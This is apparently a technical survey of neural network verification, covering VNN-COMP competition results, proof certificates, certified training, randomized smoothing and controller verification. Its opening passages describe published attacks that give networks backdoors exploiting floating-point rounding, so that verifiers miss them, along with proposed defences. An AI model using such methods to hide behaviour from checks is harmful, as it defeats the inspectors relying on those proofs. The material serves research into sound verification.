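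Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021). They built networks whose real robustness differed radically from what a leading complete verifier computed, and showed how to give any network a backdoor that the verifier would miss. As a simple defence against their particular attack, they proposed making very small random changes to the weights before the network is verified and used. In the example, changing each of the two large numbers by one part in ten million would typically shift r by around 100, so the backdoor would no longer depend on rounding. They expected other attacks of this kind to get past the defence.

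A verifier can also account for its own rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With 32-bit numbers, it would then place p between 1,000,000,000 and 1,000,000,064, and r between 0 and 64. The range for r includes both the exact value and the rounded one, so the verifier would not prove "z ≤ 2.5".

PyRAT's developers say it maintains "floating-point soundness on CPU", meaning that rounding does not invalidate its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor. The statement does not cover graphics processors. PyRAT ran on a machine without one in 2025, but its developers chose a machine with one in 2026, so some of its latest proofs may lack this protection.

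Even careful rounding does not guarantee that a proof holds for the network in use. A verifier that uses 64-bit numbers can store 1,000,000,001 exactly, so it finds r = 1 and proves the property, even though the 32-bit network outputs 3. A different order of operations can also make the verifier and the network disagree. If a neuron adds 1,000,000,000, −1,000,000,000 and 1 in that order, it gets 1, but if it adds the 1 before the negative number, it gets 0 in 32-bit arithmetic.

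In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that bounds on the output a network produces on a particular machine are much harder to compute than bounds on the output it would produce in exact arithmetic. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to networks they had built to detect the precision or order of the operations and change their behaviour accordingly.

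How much this matters depends on who made the network. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a switch like the one above, and a company that verifies its own network can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter property, such as "y ≤ 2.49" instead of "y ≤ 2.5". That precaution does not help an inspector whose supplier may have planted a switch deliberately. The inspector would need a proof for the exact software and hardware that will run the network.

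### Proofs that another program can check

A user could have a large verifier produce a *certificate*, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check, so that the user need not trust the verifier itself. For branch and bound, the certificate can be a list of the cases with a short calculation for each.

For the two-ReLU network and the property y ≤ 2.5, the certificate can use the three cases from the earlier branch-and-bound proof. Each calculation multiplies known inequalities by positive numbers and adds the results.

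| Case | Inequalities to add | Result |
|---|---|---|
| h1 inactive | h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/2, half of x1 ≤ 1, half of −x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| Both active | twice x1 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the three cases cover all possibilities, each inequality holds, and the sums are right. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding. Farkas' lemma, a result from linear algebra, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Isac, Barrett and colleagues used the lemma in 2022 to make Marabou produce certificates. Zhou and colleagues point out that this approach depends on a particular verifier and can't test most other verifiers.

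*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer (2025), addresses this limitation. Duong and Nguyen also develop NeuralSAT. The paper's certificates record only the tree of active and inactive ReLUs, which many verifiers can supply, and the checker itself proves each case again. In the paper's tests on 400 problems with 16 networks, it was considerably faster than earlier checkers.

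A certificate that includes the multipliers is larger than one that stores only the tree, but it takes less time to check. Suppose a proof has a million cases, each with 10,000 multipliers of 8 bytes. The multipliers take up 80 gigabytes, while the tree alone needs only a few megabytes. But with only the tree, the checker has to prove every case again, which takes about 28 hours at a tenth of a second per case.

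Many verifiers also simplify the network before proving anything about it, and a certificate has to justify this step too. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) divide the proof into two certificates, one showing that the simplified network satisfies the property and the other showing that the result carries over to the original. They describe the work as preliminary.

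A certificate would have exposed the average-pooling bug, provided that the checker had its own correct code for such layers. It would not account for the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic, because it too would normally describe the network as computed in exact arithmetic.

The organisers named certificates for "unsat" answers as a long-term goal in both 2025 and 2026. They do not say what the obstacles are, but several are clear. The entries use bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and commercial solvers, and no common certificate format covers them all. Checking large certificates would also add to the competition's already high computing costs. The SAT Competition could require certificates earlier because its solvers work with pure logic, for which standard formats exist. Requiring them in VNN-COMP would also exclude "unsat" answers from SobolBox and NNV's conformal method,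 which draw their conclusions from samples and so have no proof to record.

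## How much can be certified today

In the 2026 regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%, and vibecheck solved 92%. Nearly a third of the instances come from the safeNLP benchmark, which both tools solved completely. Without it, α,β-CROWN would still have solved 91%.

Most of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN did not settle involve image classifiers. Besides those in ViT and CIFAR-100, 28 are in the CORA team's benchmark, 23 in TinyImageNet and 22 in Challenging Certified Training. α,β-CROWN settled 662 of the 663 instances in the seven benchmarks about control, aircraft parts, computer systems and power grids.

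These shares do not carry over to neural networks in general. Proposers removed easy cases from some benchmarks, which lowers the shares, and simplified the networks in others, which raises them.

### What a simple verifier can settle

Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple partly to find out how many instances need a sophisticated verifier. SuperSimple first searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent (PGD). If the search fails, it computes bounds with CROWN and then with α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if neither proves the property. It never splits a problem into cases, so it would return "unknown" for "y ≤ 2.5" on the two-ReLU network from the first section.

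SuperSimple settled 1,551 instances, or 46%. More than half were in safeNLP, and without that benchmark its share falls to 32%. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982. The table compares the two tools on six benchmarks, using figures from Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Instances | SuperSimple: proofs / counterexamples | α,β-CROWN: proofs / counterexamples |
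|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 150 | 120 / 29 | 121 / 29 |
| CORA team's benchmark | 180 | 21 / 126 | 25 / 127 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 161 / 662 | 418 / 662 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 54 / 38 | 139 / 47 |
| NN4Sys | 194 | 26 / 0 | 194 / 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 0 / 33 | 127 / 33 |

Kaulen argues that a benchmark is of little use for measuring further progress if a method as simple as SuperSimple solves almost all of it. That applies to the malware benchmark, where SuperSimple missed one instance. On the CORA team's benchmark, SuperSimple settled only five fewer instances than the winner, and the winner left 28 open, so nearly every instance was either easy or too hard to settle in the short time allowed.

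SuperSimple proved nothing on CIFAR-100, as one would expect, since the proposers had removed every image that CROWN alone could prove robust. The 127 proofs on that benchmark depend on the more elaborate parts of α,β-CROWN.

Kaulen also wanted to find instances on which the leading verifiers take longer than necessary. Challenging Certified Training has a few. SuperSimple found counterexamples for three of them in 1.6 to 2.7 seconds each, while α,β-CROWN took 17 to 56 seconds. A user who mainly wants to find faults could sensibly start with SuperSimple.

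### Progress from year to year

Progress is clearest on ACAS Xu, because its properties have not changed since 2017. In the original experiments, verification took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Graphics processors don't fully explain the speedup, since nnenum proved all 139 true properties without one.

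ACAS Xu has also had little left to measure for some time. Two tools had already settled 185 of the 186 instances in 2021.

Progress is harder to judge elsewhere. Brix and colleagues point out that the benchmarks and tools change every year, and that running a tool on another year's benchmarks is not a fair test if its developers tuned it for its own year's benchmarks. The organisers carried over one image benchmark from 2020 as an unscored extra, but so few of its instances remained unsolved that there was little room to measure improvement. Brix and colleagues suggested keeping one particularly hard benchmark from each year. In 2026, the organisers still listed benchmarks designed for tracking progress among their ideas.

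Some comparisons are still possible. The next table shows how many instances α,β-CROWN settled on five benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen and colleagues) and 2026 (Ladner and colleagues).

| Benchmark | Instances in 2026 | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 129 | 160 |
| CORA team's benchmark | 180 | 153 | 152 |
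| ViT | 200 | 125 | 123 |

On CIFAR-100, the share rose from 64.5% to 80.0%. The images probably differed, because the rules call for a new random selection each year. But if both selections came from the same pool, chance is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because 15.5 percentage points is about three and a half times the standard error with 200 random images a year.

The cause of the improvement is unclear. α,β-CROWN ran on the same type of machine in both years, and it already had Clip-and-Verify in 2025. Its developers name no new technique in their description of the 2026 entry, so faster code or better settings may be responsible.

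α,β-CROWN showed no such improvement on the vision transformers, where it proved about as many properties in 2026 as in 2025. Its lead narrowed, since no other verifier proved more than 83 of the ViT properties in 2025, while vibecheck proved 111 in 2026.

### Making old instances harder

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen developed Relusplitter to get more use out of old benchmarks. It makes a network harder to verify by making more of its ReLUs unstable, without changing the network's outputs.

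A single neuron is enough to show how this is possible. Suppose its sum z always lies between 1 and 3. The ReLU is then always active and outputs z, so a verifier can treat it exactly. But z can also be written with two ReLUs:

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

The formula gives 2 + 1 − 0 for z = 3 and 2 + 0 − 1 for z = 1. Both z − 2 and 2 − z range from −1 to 1, so both ReLUs are unstable. If a verifier bounds each ReLU between two lines, as CROWN does, its upper bound on z is too high by at least 0.5 somewhere in the range, whatever slope it uses. Such errors add up across many neurons.

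The 2026 benchmark has 120 instances, some original and some rewritten. The originals come from ACAS Xu and three older sets of image classifiers, and the rewritten versions have three times the time limit. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled all 120 instances, while ACT settled 108 and SuperSimple settled 52.

Rewriting a network makes proofs harder but doesn't necessarily make counterexamples harder to find, because an attack still works with the same function. SuperSimple found all 24 known counterexamples but proved only 28 of the 96 true properties. So the benchmark separates the weaker verifiers well, but it would need harder instances to separate the best two.

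### Training networks to be verifiable

A developer can also train a network to be easier to verify. Training adjusts the weights to lower a *loss*, a number that is large when the network gives wrong or uncertain answers. For a classifier with two classes, a common loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong one. This loss shrinks as m grows.

Suppose that m is 2 for a training image. A PGD attack finds a variant within distance ε for which m is only 0.5. Interval bound propagation guarantees only that m is at least −1 for all variants. Training can then use any of three losses:

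| Loss based on | m | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original image | 2 | 0.13 |
| The worst variant the attack found | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| The interval bound | −1 | 1.31 |

The loss for the true worst variant is between 0.47 and 1.31. *Adversarial training* lowers the 0.47, but the attack may have missed worse variants. *Certified training* lowers the 1.31. Once the guaranteed value of m is positive, the interval bounds alone prove that the network is robust at this image.

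Interval bounds are loose, and training with them severely restricts the network. If a neuron has weights 3 and −2 and each input can move by 0.1, its sum can move by (3 + 2) × 0.1 = 0.5. Training therefore discourages large weights, even where they are needed to tell classes apart. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) notes that the resulting networks usually label far fewer unaltered images correctly than ordinary ones. Even so, the best current methods all use interval bounds.

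Newer methods relax the restriction by combining the bounds with an attack. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval-bound loss and the attack loss. With a weight of 0.1 on the interval bound, the loss in the example is 0.1 × 1.31 + 0.9 × 0.47, or about 0.55. SABR computes interval bounds only for a smaller box around the variant the attack found. Neither loss is guaranteed to bound the worst case, but neither needs to, because a verifier checks the trained network separately.

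### Certified accuracy

Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train the six networks in Challenging Certified Training. α,β-CROWN then checked each network's local robustness on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column adds the share of images that timed out to the certified accuracy, which gives an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy. All figures are percentages.

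| Data set and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
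| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

A verifier can certify about two thirds of CIFAR-10 test images against small changes, but only about a third against changes of up to 8/255. Standard accuracy is also lower at the larger ε, falling from 83.54% to 57.19% for the CNN-7.

Certified accuracy can mislead when many queries time out. The certified accuracy of the wide network for ε = 2/255 is almost six points lower than the ordinary CNN-7's, but more than twice as many of its queries timed out. The wide network could be the more robust of the two without the verifier being able to prove it.

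The certified networks are also less accurate than the best networks from adversarial training. The leading CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's review labels 75.28% of images correctly under attack at ε = 8/255. The certified CNN-7 for the same ε labels only 57.19% of unaltered images correctly, but it comes with robustness proofs for 35.49% of the images.

Research has raised certified accuracy considerably for small ε but hardly at all for ε = 8/255. The next table combines figures from Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos with figures for the competition's networks. CTBench, a 2025 study, tuned several training methods in the same way. The row below it gives the best results that Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos list after a more extensive search for good settings.

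| Networks | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds only, 2021 | 52.85 | 34.97 | 17.87 |
| SABR, 2023 | 62.84 | 35.13 | 20.46 |
| MTL-IBP, 2024 | 63.24 | 35.44 | 26.09 |
| Best in CTBench, 2025 | 64.41 | 35.41 | 27.73 |
| Best after the new search, 2026 | 64.54 | 35.35 | 30.67 |
| Best competition network, 2026 | 66.04 | 35.49 | 28.35 |

The differences in the middle column are about as large as the random variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points. The researchers' own best result in that column came from the oldest method, which uses only interval bounds. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, all the methods also reached similar certified accuracies, of 93 to 94%.

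A better verifier would not help much at ε = 8/255. For the 2024 MTL-IBP network, fast incomplete methods certified 34.64% of the images, and complete verification raised this to 35.44%. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the network with the same settings, only 38.06% of images withstood an attack, so even a perfect verifier could not have certified more than that. Complete verification helped more at ε = 2/255, where it raised certified accuracy from 51.35% to 63.24%.

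Published certified accuracies are probably somewhat too high, because researchers commonly choose their training settings using results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their figures comparable. When they chose the settings using separate images instead, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse.

They also compared each method across a range of settings instead of using one network per method, because a developer can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, one SABR network has a standard accuracy of 42.10% and a certified accuracy of 27.42%, while an MTL-IBP network has 39.75% and 30.67%, so which is better depends on the use.

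### The cost of the last few per cent

Of the 60,000 queries for the six competition networks, 2,994 timed out after 1,000 seconds each, so α,β-CROWN spent about 832 hours on queries it never settled. Kaulen warns that better training has limited practical value if the guarantees take too much computation to establish.

Longer time limits change the results little. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit for their CIFAR-10 networks from 1,000 to 100 seconds, the same networks were still the best. For the MTL-IBP networks with ε = 2/255, the cut reduced total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours. The researchers recommend that work on certified training aim for networks that take little compute to verify rather than for a few more proofs from ever longer runs.

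The competition benchmark concentrates on instances that are slow to solve. For each network, Kaulen drew two instances that α,β-CROWN had solved within 10 seconds, two that had taken it 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three on which it had timed out. The verifiers had about six minutes for each of the 60 instances.

α,β-CROWN did best and settled 38, or 63.3%, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Only 24 of the 60 had taken it less than 100 seconds before, so at least 14 of its answers were on the harder instances. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but no proofs. α,β-CROWN had settled 95% of the original 60,000 queries, so its much lower share here is due to the selection.

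### The limits of scale

On VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in 2026, vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. The other verifiers proved none.

These proofs cover 18 sets of images, far too few to estimate certified accuracy. Some of the sets are also very small. If only three colour values can change, the linear formulas for the second layer take less than 40 megabytes instead of 1.9 terabytes.

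The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller than VGGNet16, but α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of their 200 properties. Their proposers had kept these networks shallow, replaced one type of layer with a simpler one, and set ε to only 1/255.

How hard a network is to verify often depends more on how many inputs can vary than on how many parameters it has. The networks in the image-generation benchmark cGAN, which include vision transformers, have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the benchmark's 21 instances.

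Counterexamples are easier to find than proofs at large scale. A benchmark from Collins Aerospace in the extended track has a network with 1.2 million inputs, and four verifiers found counterexamples to all six of its properties.

No regular benchmark contains a large language model. The closest is safeNLP, where a language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The proposers reworded a sentence in many ways, converted all the versions and took the smallest box containing the results. Verifiers analyse only a second network, which has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, and check whether it gives the right label everywhere in the box.

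Work on verifying larger language models is at an early stage. *ZonoGPT: Towards an Abstract Domain for Verifying Large GPT Models* (Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, 2026) addresses them. An abstract domain is a family of sets, such as boxes or zonotopes, that a verifier uses to enclose a network's possible values. Even the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, over 1,600 times as many as the competition's vision transformers. It also contains the same kind of attention layers that make the vision transformers hard to verify.

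### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing*, another way to certify robustness, works for much larger networks because it only requires running them. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to an input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out how robust this answer is in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Suppose that the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the original network gives the top answer on a noisy copy with a probability of at least p, where p is above one half. The smoothed answer then stays the same for every input within a distance of

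σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the ℓ2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The formula holds because moving an input only shifts its cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so any network must give each answer in similar proportions on both. In the worst case, the boundary between the top answer and the others is flat and perpendicular to the shift. With p = 0.9, that boundary is 1.28σ from the original input, and an adversary has to move the input that far before half of the copies cross it.

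Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated from samples. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a distance of 1.6 for σ = 0.5. The certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Conformal prediction, which NNV uses, also gives a probabilistic guarantee, but only for inputs drawn at random. A smoothing certificate covers every input within the distance, including any an adversary chooses, and its uncertainty comes only from the sampling.

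Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by using an existing image-generation model to remove the noise before classification. The best certified network in the table above reaches 30.67% on TinyImageNet, which has smaller images and only 200 classes.

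However, the two kinds of figure measure different things. An ImageNet photograph of the usual size has 150,528 values. If an adversary changes them all equally, an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 allows a change of only 0.0013 to each, or about a third of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The certificate also covers much larger changes to a few pixels.

Smoothing also requires a product to run the network on many noisy copies of the input for every decision, because the certificate does not apply to the original network. It can't replace a verifier for properties like those of ACAS Xu, which cover a wide range of situations rather than small changes to one input.

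## What a good result says about a system in use

A high score in VNN-COMP measures a verifier, not the networks it analysed. On safeNLP, the benchmark of sentence classifiers, the best verifiers scored 100 in 2026 partly by showing that 662 of the 1,080 properties are false. Someone who wants to use a network needs to check which properties hold and then what they imply.

Take the ACAS Xu property that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. A proof of this property shows that the aircraft will avoid a collision only if four other things are true:

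1. The property captures what matters. A network could advise a turn towards the other aircraft without breaking this one.
2. The inputs in the proof include those that occur in use. The property covers only certain ranges of distance, angle and speed.
3. The aircraft runs the network that the verifier analysed, and rounding does not change its answers.
4. The rest of the system works. The sensors must report the right position, and the pilot must follow the advice in time.

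A verifier checks these assumptions only if someone builds them into the problem. The competition benchmarks differ greatly in how many they include.

### How much a property covers

The MetaRoom networks recognise objects for indoor robots. According to the proposers' description in Ladner and colleagues, a typical property lets the camera move by 0.01 millimetres in either direction along one axis, or turn by 0.00025 degrees either way. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 instances, but a robot's camera moves much further than these properties allow. It would take 500 of them to cover one centimetre and 2,000 to cover one degree. Covering every combination of the two would take a million for one object seen from roughly one place.

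The properties are also stricter than the camera movement requires. The proposers use a detailed 3D model of the room to find the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement. The verifier then lets all 5,376 pixel values vary independently within these ranges, so most of the allowed images don't correspond to any camera position. A proof still covers the real images, but a counterexample may be an image that the robot could never see.

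The property in YOLO, the object-detection benchmark, holds if at least one of the network's predictions still identifies the right object with enough confidence. As the proposers describe it, the property allows the network to also report objects that are not there, which would matter in a car that brakes for them.

The power-grid benchmark ml4acopf comes closer to a real requirement because its properties cover the rules for power balance, transmission lines, generators and voltage. Its inputs are less realistic, since the proposers acknowledge that their changes to electricity demand do not exactly match physical laws.

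### Sentences and boxes

One of the safeNLP networks recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. A chatbot could use the first to make sure it always answers that it is a machine. The networks receive each sentence as a point with 30 coordinates, and each property covers a box around a sentence and its rephrasings.

A box contains a continuous range of points, but sentences correspond to isolated points in this space, so almost none of the points in a box belong to a sentence. A small box may contain no sentence other than the one it was built around. Nobody can list the sentences in a box either, because no general method turns a point back into a sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch between boxes and sentences the embedding gap. Several of them also proposed the safeNLP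 benchmark.

To measure the gap, the study generated new rephrasings by changing characters, words or whole sentences, and counted how many fell inside the boxes. It compared cubes of fixed size with boxes drawn around rephrasings. The table gives the results for networks without special training, with ERAN as the verifier.

| Data set | Type of box | Boxes proved | New rephrasings inside a box |
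|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | Cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Robot questions | Cube, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions | Around changes to words | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Medical questions | Cube, ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical questions | Cube, ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Medical questions | Around rewritten sentences | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The smallest cubes were easy to verify but nearly useless. A cube with ε = 0.005 has sides of 0.01, so its volume in 30 dimensions is 0.01³⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰. The cubes for medical questions contained only 10 of the 11,209 new rephrasings. Casadio and colleagues conclude that anyone who looked only at the share of boxes proved would choose these cubes, and they recommend also reporting the share of new rephrasings that the boxes contain.

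Boxes drawn around rephrasings were better on both measures than cubes of similar volume. Training the networks on such boxes also made the networks much easier to verify. With a network trained this way, α,β-CROWN verified 88.41% of the boxes around rewritten medical questions.

The last column of the table still overstates what the proofs cover, because it includes sentences in boxes the verifier could not prove. The test sentences also came from some of the same rewriting programs as the boxes, and people probably phrase questions in more varied ways. Even a single box around all the robot questions in the training data, trimmed to exclude other sentences, contained only 50.91% of the new rephrasings, and ERAN could not prove that box.

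Some boxes may also contain sentences with a different meaning. In the researchers' example, the language model Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If this sentence lies in a box, a proof for the box guarantees that the network gives it the wrong label. The safeNLP proposers used Vicuna for some of their rephrasings, so the benchmark could have this problem too.

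The competition's safeNLP properties cover only sentences that should get a positive answer, so a network that answered "yes" to everything would satisfy all 1,080. A developer would have to test separately how often the network gives false alarms. Violations are also hard to interpret, because a counterexample may be an input that no sentence produces.

### Replacing parts of the system

Proposers sometimes replace part of a system to make it easier to verify. The NN4Sys proofs about a database index, for example, are about a single network that replaced the original group of networks, so they apply to the original design only if someone also shows that the two produce sufficiently similar outputs.

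The linearizenn benchmark is based on a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images of the taxiway. It would be hard to describe every image the controller might receive, so an image generator replaces the camera. The proposers used an earlier paper's network, which joins the generator and the controller. Its four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings.

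Using a generator to produce the images makes it possible to prove something about a range of aircraft positions instead of tiny changes to one photograph. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not cover snow on the taxiway if the generator cannot draw it. The distribution-shift benchmark has the same limitation, since it uses a generator to slant handwritten digits.

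### Proofs for a whole operating region

Results on small controllers support much stronger conclusions. The networks in cersyve have only two to six inputs, which describe a system's state, such as its position and speed. The properties apply to every state within fixed bounds, so no one has to choose representative test cases.

Each cersyve problem includes a *safety certificate*, a function that marks some states as safe. The verifier has to prove that every marked state satisfies the safety constraint and that the controller always takes the system from one marked state to another.

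Suppose a cart must stay within 1 metre of a central point, and each second the controller moves it halfway back to that point. The certificate marks all positions within 0.8 metres as safe, and these all satisfy the constraint. The next position from any of them is within 0.4 metres, so it is also marked, and the same argument applies at every later step. A proof about a single step therefore shows that a cart that starts in the marked region will never leave it.

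The proof depends on the model of the cart. If wind can push the cart by up to 0.4 metres per second, the next position is still within 0.8 metres and the certificate remains valid. With a stronger wind, or a motor that differs more from the model, the cart might leave the region.

LSNC-ReLU uses a related idea to show that a drone is stable. A *Lyapunov function* assigns each state a number that should fall as the drone moves. In the cart example, the distance from the centre is such a function because it halves every second. Each property covers a ring-shaped set of states where the function's value lies between two limits.

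The proposers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. A proof therefore applies to a real drone only if the approximation error is small enough, just as the cart's certificate allows for only a limited wind. At least 11 of the 80 properties are also false, since α,β-CROWN proved 68 and left at most one undecided.

These proofs support a much broader conclusion than proofs of local robustness do. An engineer can measure how far the real system departs from the model and check that the certificate allows for the difference, but measuring how well a set of test photographs represents everything a camera will see is much harder.

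### An aircraft maintenance predictor

Collins Aerospace proposed a benchmark based on a possible aviation product. Its three networks use sensor readings to estimate how long a mechanical part will last. An airline could use the estimates to plan maintenance, or an aircraft could show them to its pilots. The properties are of three kinds:

- **Robustness:** the estimate must stay close to its original value when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5 to 40%.
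- **Monotonicity:** the estimate must move in the expected direction when inputs shift by 5 to 20%.
- **Range rules:** if the inputs lie in certain ranges, the estimate must lie in a certain range too.

An engineer could recognise all three as requirements for such a product. Monotonicity, for example, can rule out a network that predicts that a part will last longer because it shows more wear. But the robustness and monotonicity properties apply only around readings picked at random from a test set, and the robustness properties allow only a few of the networks' 400 to 800 inputs to vary.

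In 2026, 17 of the 62 properties were false. A verifier that finds all 17 counterexamples and proves the rest gets full marks, but a developer would have to retrain the networks that violate their properties or justify weaker requirements.

Collins explains that safety-critical aircraft functions must be rigorously designed and verified before the authorities will approve them. It calls assessing a network's correctness and robustness a crucial step towards showing that the network has no unintended functions. In 2023, Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. Learning assurance means evidence that a trained model, and the process that produced it, meet their requirements. A verifier's proof can supply some of this evidence, but it does not show, for instance, that the training data were suitable or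 that the sensors work.

### Verifying a controller together with its system

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition on verifying physical systems, has a category for systems with neural network controllers. VNN-COMP normally checks a network's outputs for a given set of inputs, whereas this category checks where those outputs take the system over time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, in which four tools worked on 12 benchmarks, including cruise control, a drone, a docking spacecraft and a pole balanced on a cart.

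A tool starts with a set of possible initial states and repeats three steps:

1. Bound the controller's outputs for all states in the set.
2. Use the system's equations to bound every state it can reach before the controller acts again.
3. Check these states against the property, and continue with the new set.

Looseness in the bounds can grow with each round. Suppose the cart from the earlier example starts anywhere between −1 and 1, so the controller's correction is between −0.5 and 0.5. If a tool treats the position and the correction as independent, it computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next position. After ten rounds the computed range is about −58 to 58, although the real cart is within 0.001 of the centre. To avoid this, the tools keep formulas that link the controller's outputs to the state.

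The table counts the results in each tool's own list. Some benchmarks have several versions, so a tool can have more than 12 results.

| Tool | Verified | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Sasaki and colleagues do not rank the tools, because they want to show the range of existing methods. They also say that the choice of benchmarks involved compromises and may favour some tools. The tools do not always solve the same problem. CORA verified the pole-on-a-cart problem only after shrinking each initial range to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original set. One of immrax's results is unclear, because the table lists a spacecraft-like attitude control problem as violated while the text describes it as verified.

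A benchmark with a single pendulum shows that safety can depend on how the controller is connected to the system, which a proof about the network alone could not reveal. The pendulum has to swing into a safe range within half a second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified this for a controller that updates its output every 0.05 seconds. But immrax supports only controllers that update continuously, and with that change the same network failed. In a simulation from one corner of the initial set, the pendulum reached the safe range too late.

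In the VerticalCAS benchmark, the result depends on the pilot. VerticalCAS is a collision-avoidance system related to ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. Another aircraft is about 130 feet below, and the pilot's own aircraft is descending towards it at one of four speeds. The difference in altitude must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach obtained the same results:

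| Descent speed (feet per second) | Pilot accelerates moderately | Pilot makes the worst allowed choice |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Verified | Verified |
| 22.5 | Verified | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

Even this property does not cover the whole encounter. The aircraft start 25 seconds away from meeting, so the check ends 15 seconds before they meet. The benchmark defines a near collision as separation of less than 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. A proof does not rule out a near collision after the check ends, and a violation does not mean that one has already happened.

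ARCH-COMP's networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. All four tools took about three seconds or less to verify the cruise-control benchmark, in which the car in front brakes suddenly, but the proof covers only the next five seconds of driving. No tool has solved the spacecraft benchmark, where the speed limit depends on the distance from the target. The spacecraft looked stable in CORA's simulations, but the bounds on its position grew until they were useless.

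Training for robustness can make such systems easier to verify. One benchmark has two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle, one trained normally and one trained to be robust. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach and immrax verified only the robust one.

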